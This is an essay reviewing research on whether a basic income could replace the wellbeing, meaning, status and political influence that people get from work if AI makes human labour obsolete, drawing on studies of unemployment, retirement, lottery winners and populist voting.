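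Hetschko and colleagues go too far when they hold this norm solely responsible for the lasting harm of unemployment. They reason that retiring gave these people no new timetable, activity or company, but it did give them an income for life. Unemployed people in the Finnish trial also reported more satisfaction once their payments had no conditions, although nobody had reclassified them as retired. That survey is weak evidence, but it suggests that part of the German retirees' gain came from security or from being left alone by officials, both of which a basic income would provide.

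Security probably explains more of the difference than freedom from officials' pressure to take a job. For most of the period, Germany let unemployed people aged 58 and over draw benefits without having to accept job offers, so many of them were already free of that pressure.

Men who stay jobless while others retire provide a better test of the norm, because their own payments need not change. In *Why life gets better after age 50, for some*, van de Kraats, Galama and colleagues (2022) studied men aged 50 to 62 in ten European countries. Each country has an early retirement age, the youngest at which people can draw a public pension. For the jobless men in the study, it ranged from 56 to 64. The researchers compared changes in depression among jobless men who had passed this age with changes among those who had not.

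Passing the early retirement age reduced the share of jobless men with signs of depression by 15 to 23 percentage points, depending on the comparison group. More of them also began to call themselves retired, though they drew no pension. Employed men showed no such improvement. Neither did disabled men, whom society does not expect to work, or women, who in these generations were much less likely to have jobs. Van de Kraats and colleagues also checked whether more generous benefits, the approach of a secure pension or having more friends free during the day could explain the result, and found this unlikely.

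The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The estimated fall in depression reached 37 points four to five years after the early retirement age. That is almost twice the gap in depression between jobless and employed men at age 50, yet the share of men who were retired had risen by only about 20 points.

If the explanation is right, governments influence the norm when they set a pension age. Van de Kraats and colleagues add that compulsory job search and training may strengthen the norm and so harm people who cannot find work. A basic income has no such conditions, so it might weaken the norm a little over time.

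### When other people are out of work too

The norm should also weaken when many people are jobless. *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (Clark, 2003) found that unemployed people in Britain had better wellbeing when more people in their region or household, or their partner, were unemployed too, even though high unemployment makes it harder to find a job. The effect was much stronger for men. An earlier version of the paper (Clark, 2001) found that other people's unemployment often made those with jobs feel worse, perhaps because they feared losing their own.

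Clark (2003) also found that people whose wellbeing fell furthest when they lost their job were less likely to stay unemployed. Their distress may help by pushing them to apply for jobs where there are vacancies, but it would serve no purpose if labour were obsolete.

Other researchers have looked for Clark's effect and not found it. Oesch and Lipps (2013), in *Does Unemployment Hurt Less if There is More of it Around?*, followed people in Germany and Switzerland. Between 2000 and 2005, average unemployment was below 6% in Bavaria and above 16% in Saxony, but people who lost their jobs became about 10% less satisfied with their lives in both places. Unemployed women in Germany suffered more where unemployment was high. Nicolai Suppa and a co-author (2016) also concluded that unemployment remains extremely unpleasant even where it is common.

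High unemployment may weaken the norm but also worsen people's job prospects, so the two effects may cancel out. Oesch and Lipps tried to separate them by adding the unemployment rate in each person's industry, which should track that person's prospects more closely. They still found no sign that high regional unemployment made being out of work easier. But their regions were whole German states and large parts of Switzerland, and unemployed people may care more about the opinions of their neighbors and friends.

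More direct measures of the norm give clearer results. Oesch and Lipps cite a Swiss study that found unemployed people were less satisfied in communities where more residents had voted to cut unemployment benefits. Chan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 29 studies in which unemployment did more harm in countries with a stronger norm to work. They also describe German research in which living with a partner made unemployment worse for men and milder for women, which fits the idea that people still expect a man to earn.

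A strong norm of working therefore probably makes being unemployed worse, but high unemployment does not reliably weaken the norm. The people of Marienthal lost their jobs at about the same time, and most still became resigned or worse, though they were also very poor and the rest of Austria was still working.

Having jobless neighbours does not seem to protect people's health either, since the Danish plant closures raised mortality more where local unemployment was high. A man may feel less ashamed when his neighbours are also out of work, and still have less money and worse prospects. Surveys of life satisfaction could therefore miss harm that is visible in a town's death records.

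### Lottery winners mostly keep working

A large lottery prize lets people choose whether to keep their job, and most keep it. In the American and Swedish studies that Chan and colleagues collected, 85% to 89% of winners kept working. The average prize, in 2026 dollars, ranged from just under $400,000 in the Swedish study to $7.2 million in one of the American studies.

The Swedish prizes were too small to show much about whether people would work if they didn't need the money. Spread over 25 years, $400,000 comes to $16,000 a year before interest, so a 40-year-old winner would probably still need a wage. The American winners are better evidence because those who kept working had won $5.2 million on average, though a few very large jackpots can raise an average a lot.

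Many winners did buy some free time. Some of the Swedes took unpaid leave for a few weeks at a time, and others cut their hours. Winners were more likely to keep working if they had rewarding jobs or saw work as central to who they were, and older winners were more likely to retire.

So most people want some work when it is available and they can set the terms. The studies suggest that few people with jobs would quit if they could add a basic income to their wages. They do not show that lottery winners would be unhappy without a job. The norm to work may be part of what keeps winners in one, since a healthy 35-year-old who stops working is expected to explain why.

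Nearly nine in ten lottery winners keep working. People whose labour was obsolete would not have that option, though many would probably still want to work. In a Swedish survey that Oesch and Lipps cite, 66% of long-term unemployed people said they would work even after a major lottery win, compared with 63% of those who had been unemployed for less time.

### The verdict from Google DeepMind researchers

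Chan and colleagues draw on all these groups, and on dependent spouses and citizens of the Gulf states, to explain why some people do well without ordinary employment. They identify three factors:

1. Agency and choice, meaning whether people stopped work voluntarily and whether they keep control of their lives afterwards.
2. Other sources of the latent benefits, such as volunteering, hobbies or a job that the state provides.
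3. Social context, which includes both the norm to work and the safety net.

They conclude that purely material measures such as basic income are valuable but "highly insufficient". In their view, a basic income would not replace the latent benefits of work or remove the pressure to conform to the norm of working, and it could leave people dependent on whoever pays it.

This wording is stronger than the paper's evidence. Elsewhere, the paper says only that cash transfers "may be insufficient", and that basic income might come closer to being enough in a society with a weaker norm to work. This claim fits the studies better.

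They also left out the basic income experiments, partly because participants in these trials generally still work or need to, and partly because the trials already get a lot of attention. The first reason is fair, since nearly all the German recipients had jobs. But the omission means that they inferred their verdict on basic income from other groups. The German trial would have complicated that verdict, because recipients' mental health and life satisfaction improved for years.

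Retired people are the review's best example of people who do well without a job, and most of them live on a regular payment with no duty to work. A pension differs from a basic income in that people usually qualify for it by age and years of contributions. Still, the satisfaction of retired people is hardly evidence that a regular payment falls far short of making up for the loss of work.

The three factors themselves are well supported. Chan and colleagues chose studies by their own judgement rather than a fixed protocol. This is normal for such a broad subject, but it means they could have favoured studies that fit their argument.

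### Could a universal payment make joblessness more like retirement?

Retirement usually brings other advantages besides a pension. Most people choose it, many of their friends are retiring too, and they aren't expected to go back to work. Others tend to think they have earned it. A basic income would provide secure money and remove the official duty to look for a job. Whether it also brought the other advantages of retirement would depend largely on how many other people still had jobs.

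If automation displaced only some workers, joblessness would remain quite unlike retirement. Everyone would receive the basic income, so receiving it would not single people out the way claiming unemployment benefit does, but not having a job still would. In a poll that Chan and colleagues cite, 67% of Americans agreed that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. A monthly payment is unlikely to change how they see a neighbour who doesn't work. The payment would most help displaced workers in their late fifties and early sixties, who could call themselves retired without anyone objecting.

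The effects of widespread displacement are harder to judge. The norm might weaken as more people lost their jobs, but the British and German studies reached different conclusions about this. In those studies, high unemployment also brought money worries, which may have hidden some of the relief from a weaker norm. A generous basic income would reduce those worries, so it might improve wellbeing more in this scenario than the German results suggest.

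However, the remaining jobs could keep unemployed people unhappy. Hetschko and colleagues observe that people adapt better to being widowed than to being unemployed, and suggest that the hope of finding a job keeps the unemployed unhappy. Under widespread displacement, people would still hope for one of the remaining jobs, but there wouldn't be enough for everyone who wanted one.

If there were almost no market for human labour, a basic income could make joblessness much more like retirement. Nobody could reasonably expect a neighbour to have a job, although the norm of working might take a generation to disappear. But people would not have chosen to stop working. Forced retirees fare worse than voluntary ones, but they live among people who did have a choice, and nobody knows how much having no choice hurts when nobody has one. People would probably also still experience the cognitive decline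 that retirement causes, since a weaker norm would not exercise their memory.

### Why 25 is different from 65

Research on retirement mostly describes people who had already worked for decades. A woman of 65 who stops nursing has friends who are stopping too, and she can still tell people that she was a nurse. A 25-year-old whose labour is already obsolete has no such past and may have sixty years to fill instead of twenty. The average retiree loses only a little sense of purpose, but nobody has measured that loss over sixty years without work.

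Younger people also face a stronger expectation to work. Van de Kraats and colleagues argue that an unemployed man of 50 probably faces more stigma than one of 62, because most men his age work. The same reasoning applies to 30-year-olds, and to 25-year-olds who have finished studying. Chan and colleagues add that unemployment in youth may leave particularly severe psychological scars.

Students are a partial exception. Many have no job, yet Paul and colleagues found that they had almost as much of the latent benefits as workers did. People accept that a student need not have a job, and a course provides deadlines and classmates. Young people can evidently do without a job if they have another recognised role. But most students expect their course to lead to a career, and if it didn't, studying might bring less respect and feel less worthwhile.

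If hardly anyone worked, young people might find it easier than their parents, because someone who grew up without expecting a job would have no career to lose. A 55-year-old engineer would have spent thirty years building a life around skills that employers no longer needed, and would be too young to feel that it was time to retire.

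## Can the meaning that people find in work be found elsewhere?

People without jobs could still live meaningful lives if the things that make work meaningful also exist outside it. Philosophers often require more of a meaningful life than a sense of purpose. In Susan Wolf's influential account, a life has meaning when a person cares deeply about activities that are also worth doing by some standard beyond her own feelings. A man who spent every day at a slot machine might feel full of purpose without having a meaningful life in this sense. A cash trial that raised people's sense of purpose would therefore not settle the philosophical dispute over whether life without a job can be meaningful.

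### Four goods that jobs provide

In *The goods of work (other than money!)* (2016), the philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog list four things besides pay that people want from work: excellence, social contribution, community and social recognition. Their list overlaps with Jahoda's but adds excellence and leaves out time structure. They argue that money cannot buy any of the four, and that a person can have one without the others. We can therefore ask whether each good requires a job, and whether it requires other people to depend on the result.

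Excellence means becoming good at something difficult, and it does not require company, recognition or certainty that the work will benefit anyone. Gheaus and Herzog give the example of the young Karl Marx, who lacked all three while grappling with complicated ideas. Excellence does take a great deal of time, which most adults have only at work, but a basic income could give them that time.

Social contribution does not require a job either, since many people care for relatives unpaid. But it does require that somebody need or want the result. Gheaus and Herzog imagine a lonely gravedigger who gets no esteem or company from her work but knows that it matters. If a machine would otherwise dig the same graves at no cost, her digging would make little difference to anyone. Jens Jørund Tyssedal argues in *Good Work* that Gheaus and Herzog underrate social contribution, because most people want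 the other goods of work only if part of their life is about helping others. If he is right, social contribution is the most important good of work as well as the hardest to have without being needed.

Community, in their sense, is doing things together with people on fairly free and equal terms. A choir can offer more of it than a warehouse with a bullying manager. The group doesn't have to produce anything that outsiders depend on, but its members often depend on one another, as when a choir has only one tenor.

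Recognition requires other people's good opinion, so being useful does not always earn it. Gheaus and Herzog describe insurance brokers who treat their customers well but get no credit because the industry has a bad name. People can in principle gain recognition without a job, but Gheaus and Herzog think paid work gives most people today by far the most opportunities for it.

None of the four goods strictly requires a job, and only social contribution always depends on somebody wanting the result. Gheaus and Herzog accept that a basic income would weaken the case for making employers provide these goods, because people could afford to look for them elsewhere. However, they have in mind a society where jobs take up the time people would need to do so. If human labor became obsolete, people would have that time, but much of the need for their contributions could disappear.

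### How many jobs feel pointless?

People would have less to lose if their jobs rarely provided these goods. The anthropologist David Graeber argued in a 2013 essay and a 2018 book that huge numbers of people have "bullshit jobs", which are so pointless or harmful that even the people doing them cannot justify them. He cited a poll in which 37% of British workers said their job made no meaningful contribution to the world, and a Dutch poll with a similar result. He concluded that more than half of all work was pointless if you include jobs that seem useful but exist to support the pointless ones.

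Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2022), in *Alienation Is Not ‘Bullshit’*, tested Graeber's claims on a large European survey of working conditions. Of almost 30,000 employees surveyed in 2015, only 4.8% said they rarely or never felt their work was useful. Graeber thought such jobs were multiplying, but the figure had fallen from 7.2% in 2005, and he was also mostly wrong about which workers have them.

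| Occupation | Graeber's view | Rarely or never feel useful |
|---|---|---|
| Legal, social and cultural professionals | Lawyers' jobs are mostly pointless | 1.3% |
| Business and administration professionals | Mostly pointless | 1.9% |
| Sales workers | Mostly pointless, except in shops | 7.7% |
| Cleaners and helpers | Useful | 8.1% |
| Refuse collectors and similar workers | Useful | 9.7% |
| Labourers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport | Useful | 15.2% |

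Much of the gap between 37% and 4.8% comes from the questions. The British poll asked about contributing to "the world", and a plumber may be useful to her whole street without feeling that she does that. Soffia and colleagues used an easier test, counting a job as useful even if the worker felt useful only "sometimes". Dur and van Lent's *Socially Useless Jobs*, which covers 100,000 workers in 47 countries, found a share between the two, with about 8% calling their job socially useless. Another 17% had doubts, and neither share showed a trend over time.

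American data support Graeber more. *'Bullshit' After All?* (Walo, 2023) analysed a survey of 1,811 workers, 19% of whom rarely or never felt useful to society. According to the University of Zurich's *Many people feel their jobs are pointless*, people in finance and sales were more than twice as likely as others to feel this way, even among workers with equally routine jobs, similar autonomy and similar management. Graeber was probably right, at least about the United States, that some occupations feel more pointless than others. But he greatly exaggerated how many people have such jobs. Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, published in April 2026, reports that more than 80% of workers in the EU find their work useful.

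Graeber assumed that workers are the best judges of whether their job is useful. Soffia and colleagues think many workers who call their job useless are reacting to bad management and to having no chance to use their abilities, which they connect with Marx's idea of alienation. That would explain why some refuse collectors call their work useless, although it is plainly useful.

Workers who feel useless at work tend to have much lower wellbeing. In Britain, they scored 49 on a 0-to-100 wellbeing index, compared with 65 for other workers, a gap of about 0.7 SD. The job is not necessarily the cause, since unhappy people may also undervalue what they do. Still, most workers feel useful, and becoming obsolete would threaten that feeling. A basic income would make it easier for the minority who feel useless to leave their jobs.

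### The case for a life without jobs

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs gave the best-known philosophical defence of basic income in *Real Freedom for All* (1995). He argued that people are really free only if they have the means as well as the legal right to do what they might want to do. He concluded that the state should pay the highest basic income it can sustain to everyone, including people who surf all day instead of working. He also treated jobs as scarce assets, so people who have one owe something to people who want one.

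Van Parijs wants the payment to give people options, and he doesn't want the state to judge how they use them. He doesn't claim that the payment will make anyone's life meaningful, so evidence that some recipients feel aimless would not refute him. But his argument also doesn't show that people will find enough to do. If labour became obsolete, no payment, however large, could give people the option of a job that somebody needed done. By his own standard, people who wanted such a job would be less free in that respect.

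John Danaher, an Irish philosopher of technology, goes further and welcomes the end of jobs. In *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2017), he considers only meaning, leaving aside the question of who gets the money. He argues that people already find excellence, community, status and ways to contribute in hobbies and voluntary activities, and would find more if they had to spend less time earning a living. *Automation and Utopia is now available*, IEET's summary of his 2019 book, gives his conclusion that people should try to "hasten the obsolescence of humans in the arena of work".

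He is much less optimistic about automating the rest of life, which he thinks would undermine human achievement and leave people distracted and easier to manipulate. He considers having people merge with technology to keep up with the machines, but rejects this partly because it would still demand a life of work, according to the Dublin Review of Books. He prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, in which people devote themselves to games and virtual worlds.

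Games can provide some of the meaning that people find in work. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Nobody needs a golf ball to be in a hole, so a robot that could put it there every time would not make golf pointless. Computers have beaten the best human chess players for decades, and millions of people still play. Players can achieve excellence and find company and some recognition, but they rarely make a social contribution, since the obstacles are unnecessary by design.

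Danaher is less convincing in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, where he takes inspiration from the hikikomori, people in Japan who withdraw from society, often for years. He acknowledges that many see this as a serious mental health condition, and he defends only the general idea of withdrawing from economic life. But the hikikomori have usually withdrawn from other people too, and so from most sources of community and recognition.

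### The achievement gap

Danaher has also written about a problem that his own proposal has to overcome. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, argue that automation makes it harder to achieve anything at work, even for people who keep their jobs. In their account, the size of an achievement depends on four things:

1. how valuable the result is
2. how far the person brought it about, as opposed to luck
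3. how much effort, time or training it cost
4. how voluntary it was.

Automation tends to reduce the first three. A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm still fetches the parcel, but has no say in how. A technician who maintains the machines is necessary to the work but doesn't do it, like a band's road crew at a concert. When a machine takes over the whole job, the worker can no longer achieve anything through that job.

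Danaher and Nyholm begin with Lee Sedol, a South Korean who won 18 world titles at the board game Go. In 2016 he lost 4–1 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo. He retired in 2019, saying that he would not be at the top even if he became number one. His story challenges the hope of finding meaning in games, because Lee's job was a game and he still lost his reason to play. But he lost the chance to be the best, which amateurs never had, so his story may not apply to them.

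Danaher and Nyholm also count Lee's titles as achievements, although they think his winning was neither good nor bad for the world. If they are right, people could keep achieving things in games and hobbies long after machines had surpassed them, and with a basic income they would do so more freely than most people do their jobs. These achievements would still lack a valuable result. Danaher and Nyholm add that achievement gaps could open in other activities as automation spreads beyond work.

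In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, the philosopher Lucas Scripter distinguishes the weak claim that automation may create some achievement gaps from the strong claim that it reduces opportunities for achievement on balance. The warehouse and Lee Sedol examples support only the weak claim. To establish the strong one, Danaher and Nyholm would also have to count the achievements that AI makes possible, such as an amateur making an animated film that would once have taken a studio.

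### Has work always mattered this much?

In *Work and meaning in the age of AI*, the economist Daniel Susskind (2023) concludes that the relationship between work and meaning is "highly contingent", varying with the person, the period, the place and the jobs on offer. Ancient Thebes barred from office anyone who had been in trade during the previous ten years, and Aristotle called the life of artisans and tradesmen ignoble. When people in 17 advanced economies described what gives their life meaning, only 25% mentioned their occupation. The share who find some meaning in work is probably higher, because people answering such a question mention only what comes to mind first.

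Susskind infers that a job can be enough to give someone meaning but is not necessary for it. He adds that in a society where most adults had no job, people might find meaning in whatever they spent most of their time doing.

Ancient Greece is a good example of meaning without paid work, but a poor example of meaning in a society that can manage without anybody's effort. Greek citizens who looked down on trade still had duties that their city depended on. In Athens, they voted in the assembly, sat on juries and fought in wars, while slaves did much of the work that supported them.

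Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, doubts that people can change as easily as societies do over centuries. In reply to Susskind, he wrote that it would be unwise to assume that much of the current generation, or perhaps even the next, could adapt smoothly to life without work.

### Why other sources of meaning may not help

Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, turns this doubt into a philosophical argument. Published in the journal *AI & Society*, it concerns only a transitional period, in which many people have lost their jobs and many others still work. It goes as follows:

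1. Suppose that Susskind is right that work matters only because of how people and societies happen to be, and that Danaher is right that there are plenty of other sources of meaning, some of them better.
2. People look for meaning in a particular society. Today's societies treat a job as proof of a person's worth and offer many ways to contribute only through employers, so losing a job does more damage than it would elsewhere. Scripter calls this the embeddedness of meaning.
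3. An activity gives meaning to someone's life partly because of the commitments and identity that she has built around it over years. Scripter calls this thickness. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who wrote of "ground projects" that give a person reason to go on living.
4. People cannot move these commitments to something else at will. An activity may therefore be an excellent source of meaning in general and still do nothing for a particular person.
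5. AI could remove someone's source of meaning suddenly, which Scripter calls a "meaning whack", and could eliminate a whole kind of role or skill, which he calls a "meaning wipe". The speed makes it hard to adapt, and the scale makes it hard to find a similar role.
6. So some people will suffer a loss that other sources of meaning do not make up for, however plentiful those sources are.

Scripter suspects that a basic income will be necessary, but as a remedy for the economic loss rather than this one.

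The argument is persuasive about some people but gives little indication of how many. Step 3 applies only to those who have built much of their identity around a job, and in Jacobs's survey a slight majority of workers said they would leave theirs for 80% of their salary or less. Scripter also accepts that people can form new commitments, though it may take a long time and some may never manage it. Most American retirees in Wang's samples kept or regained their wellbeing after leaving careers of several decades. Wellbeing is not quite the same as meaning, and these retirees left at an age when people expect to stop working, but the finding suggests that many people recover.

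The phrase "make up for" a loss is also ambiguous. Scripter compares losing a career to grief. A widower may remarry and be as happy as before, but his second wife does not replace the first. In the same way, a person could end up with as meaningful a life as she had before and still have lost something for good. The argument shows convincingly that such lasting losses will be common, but not that most people's lives will be less meaningful in the end.

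### A translator whose craft machines have taken over

Consider a 52-year-old woman who has translated Portuguese novels and business contracts into English for 25 years. Publishers and law firms now use AI, which translates in minutes, well enough that readers don't notice the difference. Suppose she receives a basic income equal to her old earnings.

She still has her skill and can spend a whole winter on one difficult poem, so she may have more opportunity for excellence than when she had to finish three contracts a week. She can meet other translators, though fewer each year, since hardly anyone is training to become one. The respect she used to get from editors will fade more quickly.

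Her contribution as a translator is almost entirely gone. English readers used to be unable to read a Brazilian novelist until she, or somebody like her, had translated the books. Now other versions exist, and nobody is waiting for hers. She could teach Portuguese at a community centre or help new immigrants at the doctor's, if they preferred a person to an app. But she has thought of herself as a translator since her twenties, and if she takes up gardening instead, she will be a beginner at something she never cared much about. Scripter describes this loss, and replacing her income does not undo it.

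A girl born in the year the translator lost her last client would not suffer the same loss, because she would have no identity as a translator to rebuild. She might learn Portuguese for pleasure, just as some people now learn calligraphy and don't feel deprived that nobody needs them to copy out books by hand. Scripter cites the philosopher Harvey Lederman, who makes the same point about future generations that have never known work.

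She would, however, grow up without the chance to be needed in that way. This hardly matters if she can become a nurse or an electrician instead, just as few people today are worse off because there are no jobs for scribes. But if machines did those jobs and all the others too, she could miss out on something important, even though she never had it and might not notice its absence.

### Which losses would be permanent?

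A transitional generation, or perhaps two, would bear most of the damage to existing identities and most of the shame of being jobless in a society that still expects people to work. A permanent loss would have to affect people who had never expected a job, and the most likely one is the loss of being needed.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has long written about advanced AI, considers the extreme version of this possibility in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He imagines a world where machines can do everything better than people, including the things people do outside work. If a pill kept everyone fit, people would lose their usual reason to jog. If a robot were better at choosing presents or looking after a toddler, people would no longer need to do even those things. They could still play the games Danaher describes, but there would be little they needed to do.

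Bostrom thinks such a life could still be very good. People could have pleasure, absorbing experiences, activities worth doing for their own sake and goals they set themselves. Some real purposes, such as keeping a promise or carrying on a family's traditions, might also remain because only a particular person can fulfil them. According to Scripter, Bostrom also suggests in the book that new desires, ambitious projects or competition for status might keep people working indefinitely, and that the harms of unemployment may not apply in a world where nobody has had a job for a long time.

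An essay in the New Statesman (2019) concludes more pessimistically that a society without work would undermine the relationships that make life meaningful. Needing things from one another does bring people together. Neighbours get to know each other by borrowing ladders and minding each other's children, and they would do less of this if machines did it all. But machines cannot meet every need, because some needs are for a particular person. A girl in a school play, for example, wants her father in the audience.

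Knell and Rüther (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work*, take a position between these two. They argue that a life without wage work would lose specific sources of meaning but could still be meaningful enough, and they reject Danaher's reliance on games. This seems the most plausible view for people with close family and friends, who would still need them. It is less plausible for people without them. A nurse or a bus driver who lives alone is useful to strangers every working day, and a basic income would not give them another way to be useful.

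## Does living on payments leave people without status or influence?

If a bus driver's labour becomes obsolete, her neighbours may respect her less. She can no longer win a pay rise by refusing to drive. The government may also have less reason to listen to her, because it now pays her a basic income instead of collecting tax on her wages.

Esteem, bargaining power and political weight don't always go together. A retired judge may be highly respected but has no labour to withhold, while refuse collectors can disrupt a city by striking without getting much respect. A basic income could therefore make up for the loss of one of these without making up for the loss of the others.

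### Status decline and the populist right

Political scientists have studied the loss of esteem closely because many think it helps explain the rise of right-wing populist parties. Gidron and Hall (2017) report in *The Politics of Social Status* that these parties' share of the vote in European national elections rose from less than 2% in 1980 to more than 12% by the time they wrote. They focus on subjective social status, or how much respect people believe they get from the rest of society. In surveys from 20 developed democracies, people with lower subjective status were more likely to support these parties. The status of men without a college education had also fallen relative to other people's in many of the countries since 1987.

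Gidron and Hall suggest that such men turn to the right, even though left-wing parties usually promise them more money, because talk of national greatness appeals to people who have few other sources of status. They also cite psychological research in which threats to people's status made them more hostile to outsiders. Support for these right-wing parties is especially strong among people slightly above the bottom in income and occupation, who still have some standing to lose.

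However, the surveys may not measure status well. They ask people to place themselves on a ladder from the top of society to the bottom. In *Subjective social status and the populist right*, Anderson (2025) asked 36 British adults to think aloud as they answered, and found that they understood the question in different ways. Anderson concludes that the answers mix status with economic position, wellbeing and a good deal of noise. Some of the apparent effect of status may therefore come from money or unhappiness.

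Kurer's *The Declining Middle* followed individual workers in Germany, Switzerland and Britain over time. Fear of social decline, more than actual hardship, drove support for conservative and right-wing populist parties among people in routine jobs. That support faded once they left those jobs, whether they moved up or down. The political reaction to AI could therefore be strongest before most people have lost anything, among workers who expect to.

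Automation seems to affect how people vote. PRI's *The Italian job* (2022) describes a study of elections between 1999 and 2015 in which exposure to automation raised the probability of voting for a radical-right party by 2.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 4.8%. But Gallego and Kurer (2022), in *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, point out that recent technology has created more winners than losers, and that the winners tend to support the political status quo. If AI made most people's labour obsolete, the winners might no longer outnumber the losers.

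### Why benefits have not reliably calmed voters

*Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?* (Gingrich, 2019) pooled 20 waves of an international survey and found that workers exposed to technological change were more likely than others to vote for the mainstream left, but also for right-wing populists. Government compensation had little effect on this pattern. Where spending and labour market rules did make a difference, more of both was associated with more populist voting among the affected workers. IFOW, a British research institute, gives one explanation in a summary of the same title, which is that losing money pushes voters to the left while losing status pushes them to the populist right. If so, a benefit payment would not address the loss that leads some workers to vote for populists.

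In *Compensation, Austerity, and Populism*, Foster and Frieden reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Across 189 national elections in Western Europe between 1990 and 2017, they found that populist parties did worse where governments spent more on people out of work. From survey data, they estimate that labour market spending 25% above average is associated with a fall from 13% to 7% in an average voter's likelihood of supporting a populist party. A 20% cut from 1995 levels is associated with a rise of six percentage points, and the link is stronger among people who have been unemployed for three months or more.

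That is a suspiciously large effect for a modest amount of money. Countries with generous benefits may also have stronger unions or more trust in government, and Foster and Frieden accept that their data cannot establish cause. Still, they studied voters in general and Gingrich studied workers exposed to technology, so both could be right. It is safer to say that transfers have not reliably reduced populism than to make the common claim that they don't reduce it.

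*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) cites research in which workers who fear automation tended to support compensation, but not necessarily spending on things like education. Unemployment benefits may fall short because they reach people only after they lose their jobs, while Kurer's workers were afraid beforehand. A basic income would reach them while they still have jobs. It might calm their worries about money but not about rank, because an equal payment to everyone leaves people in the same order. *Who is left behind?*, a study of radical-right voting, raises the possibility that what matters to voters is how their money compares with other people's.

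Some voters also blame job losses on the wrong cause. Gallego and Kurer argue that automation is hard to see, and that politicians often find it more useful to blame immigration or trade. A man who thinks immigrants took his job may not see a basic income as an answer. Jacobs tested the broader idea that losing the non-financial benefits of work drives the political reaction, and found only partial support.

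### Why serve people whose labour you don't need?

Even if everyone on a basic income felt respected, they might have little power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to function. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may matter more, though it is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed people.

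Their argument about governments goes roughly as follows:

1. States need their citizens' taxes, so they have a reason to educate them and keep them productive.
2. They also need people to serve as soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or let a government fall.
3. AI could generate most of the taxable income and take over much of the policing, fighting and administration.
4. A government that ignored its citizens would then lose less money and face less resistance.
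5. Elections might continue, but have less effect on what the government does.

This can happen without any AI system seizing power if firms and states keep choosing the cheaper or more effective option, under pressure from competitors who do the same.

People could receive a basic income and still lose economic influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which people live well on redistribution or investments while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In their worse scenario, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, so even necessities become hard to afford. A payment that rose only with average prices might not protect people if housing and electricity costs rose much faster.

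Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in their essay series The Intelligence Curse, which compares AI to oil. Governments that live on oil money have less need for a productive population, and many have neglected their people. Economists call this the resource curse. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest that when taxes on AI companies provide a share similar to oil's in those countries, the curse is taking hold.

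The Intelligence Curse also gives an older example of how power can depend on being useful. In the account it cites, bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite dominated. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and power and wealth then became more evenly spread.

Oil states differ too much for revenue alone to determine how their citizens fare. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. Oman cut child mortality from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that attributes such differences to whether rulers faced a credible threat of revolt. Oman's record also casts doubt on its inclusion in a list of countries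 where most citizens live in abject poverty, which appears in *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax AI before governments lose their reason to share.

Norway is the more hopeful exception. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and it saved much of the oil revenue in a public fund. Drago and Laine accept that strong democracies can escape the curse. They doubt that many countries can copy Norway, and they expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to make revolt a much weaker threat than it was in Oman. They add that a country that taxed its AI companies to pay for a basic income could fall behind countries that didn't.

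### The vote, and the example of pensioners

People don't need a job to vote, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out in reply to Kulveit and colleagues that they will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. If most adults lived on a basic income, they would also be a majority with a strong shared interest in protecting it, which unemployed people have never been.

Pensioners show that a group can have political weight without doing paid work. Older people vote at high rates, and politicians in many countries are afraid to cut pensions. Pensioners can also concentrate on a few programmes that matter to them all, while workers' interests vary by trade and industry. Such programmes do not depend only on self-interest. According to Political Quarterly, four in ten British pensioners want more spending on education, compared with three in ten who want more on pensions. Younger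 voters may support pensions because they have parents and expect to grow old.

Pensioners' political influence is weaker evidence than it seems, because they live in countries that still depend on human workers, soldiers and officials, many of whom are their children. A government that stopped holding elections would anger people it needs. Pensioners' votes may therefore count partly because of other people's labour, and they might lose influence if AI replaced those people too.

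The protection the vote gives may therefore depend more on who staffs the army, police and civil service than on how many citizens have jobs. Even with mass unemployment, a country could have officials who refuse to carry out an illegal order. Kulveit and colleagues do not show how likely an established democracy is to get from step 4 of their argument to step 5, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios like theirs for leaving such mechanisms out. But it would be rash to assume that voting rights will hold without the support they have had so far, and basic income does little to determine whether they will.

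### Depending on a husband or an oil state

Joanna Bryson, who teaches AI governance in Berlin, argues in *Basic Income Is Posthumanist* (2025) that payments are a poor source of security because people are safest when others depend on them. A government that decided it couldn't afford to support everyone could stop paying. She would rather raise the minimum wage and improve working conditions so that people can hire each other. That would help while employers still wanted workers, but not if labour were obsolete.

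Research on financially dependent spouses supports part of her worry. Chan and colleagues report that financial independence helps women leave unhappy marriages, without making satisfied wives more likely to divorce. Husbands who rely entirely on their wives' income report more psychological discomfort than husbands in couples who contribute about equally. When couples divorce after 50, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average and men's by 21%, partly because many of the women gave up paid work to raise children.

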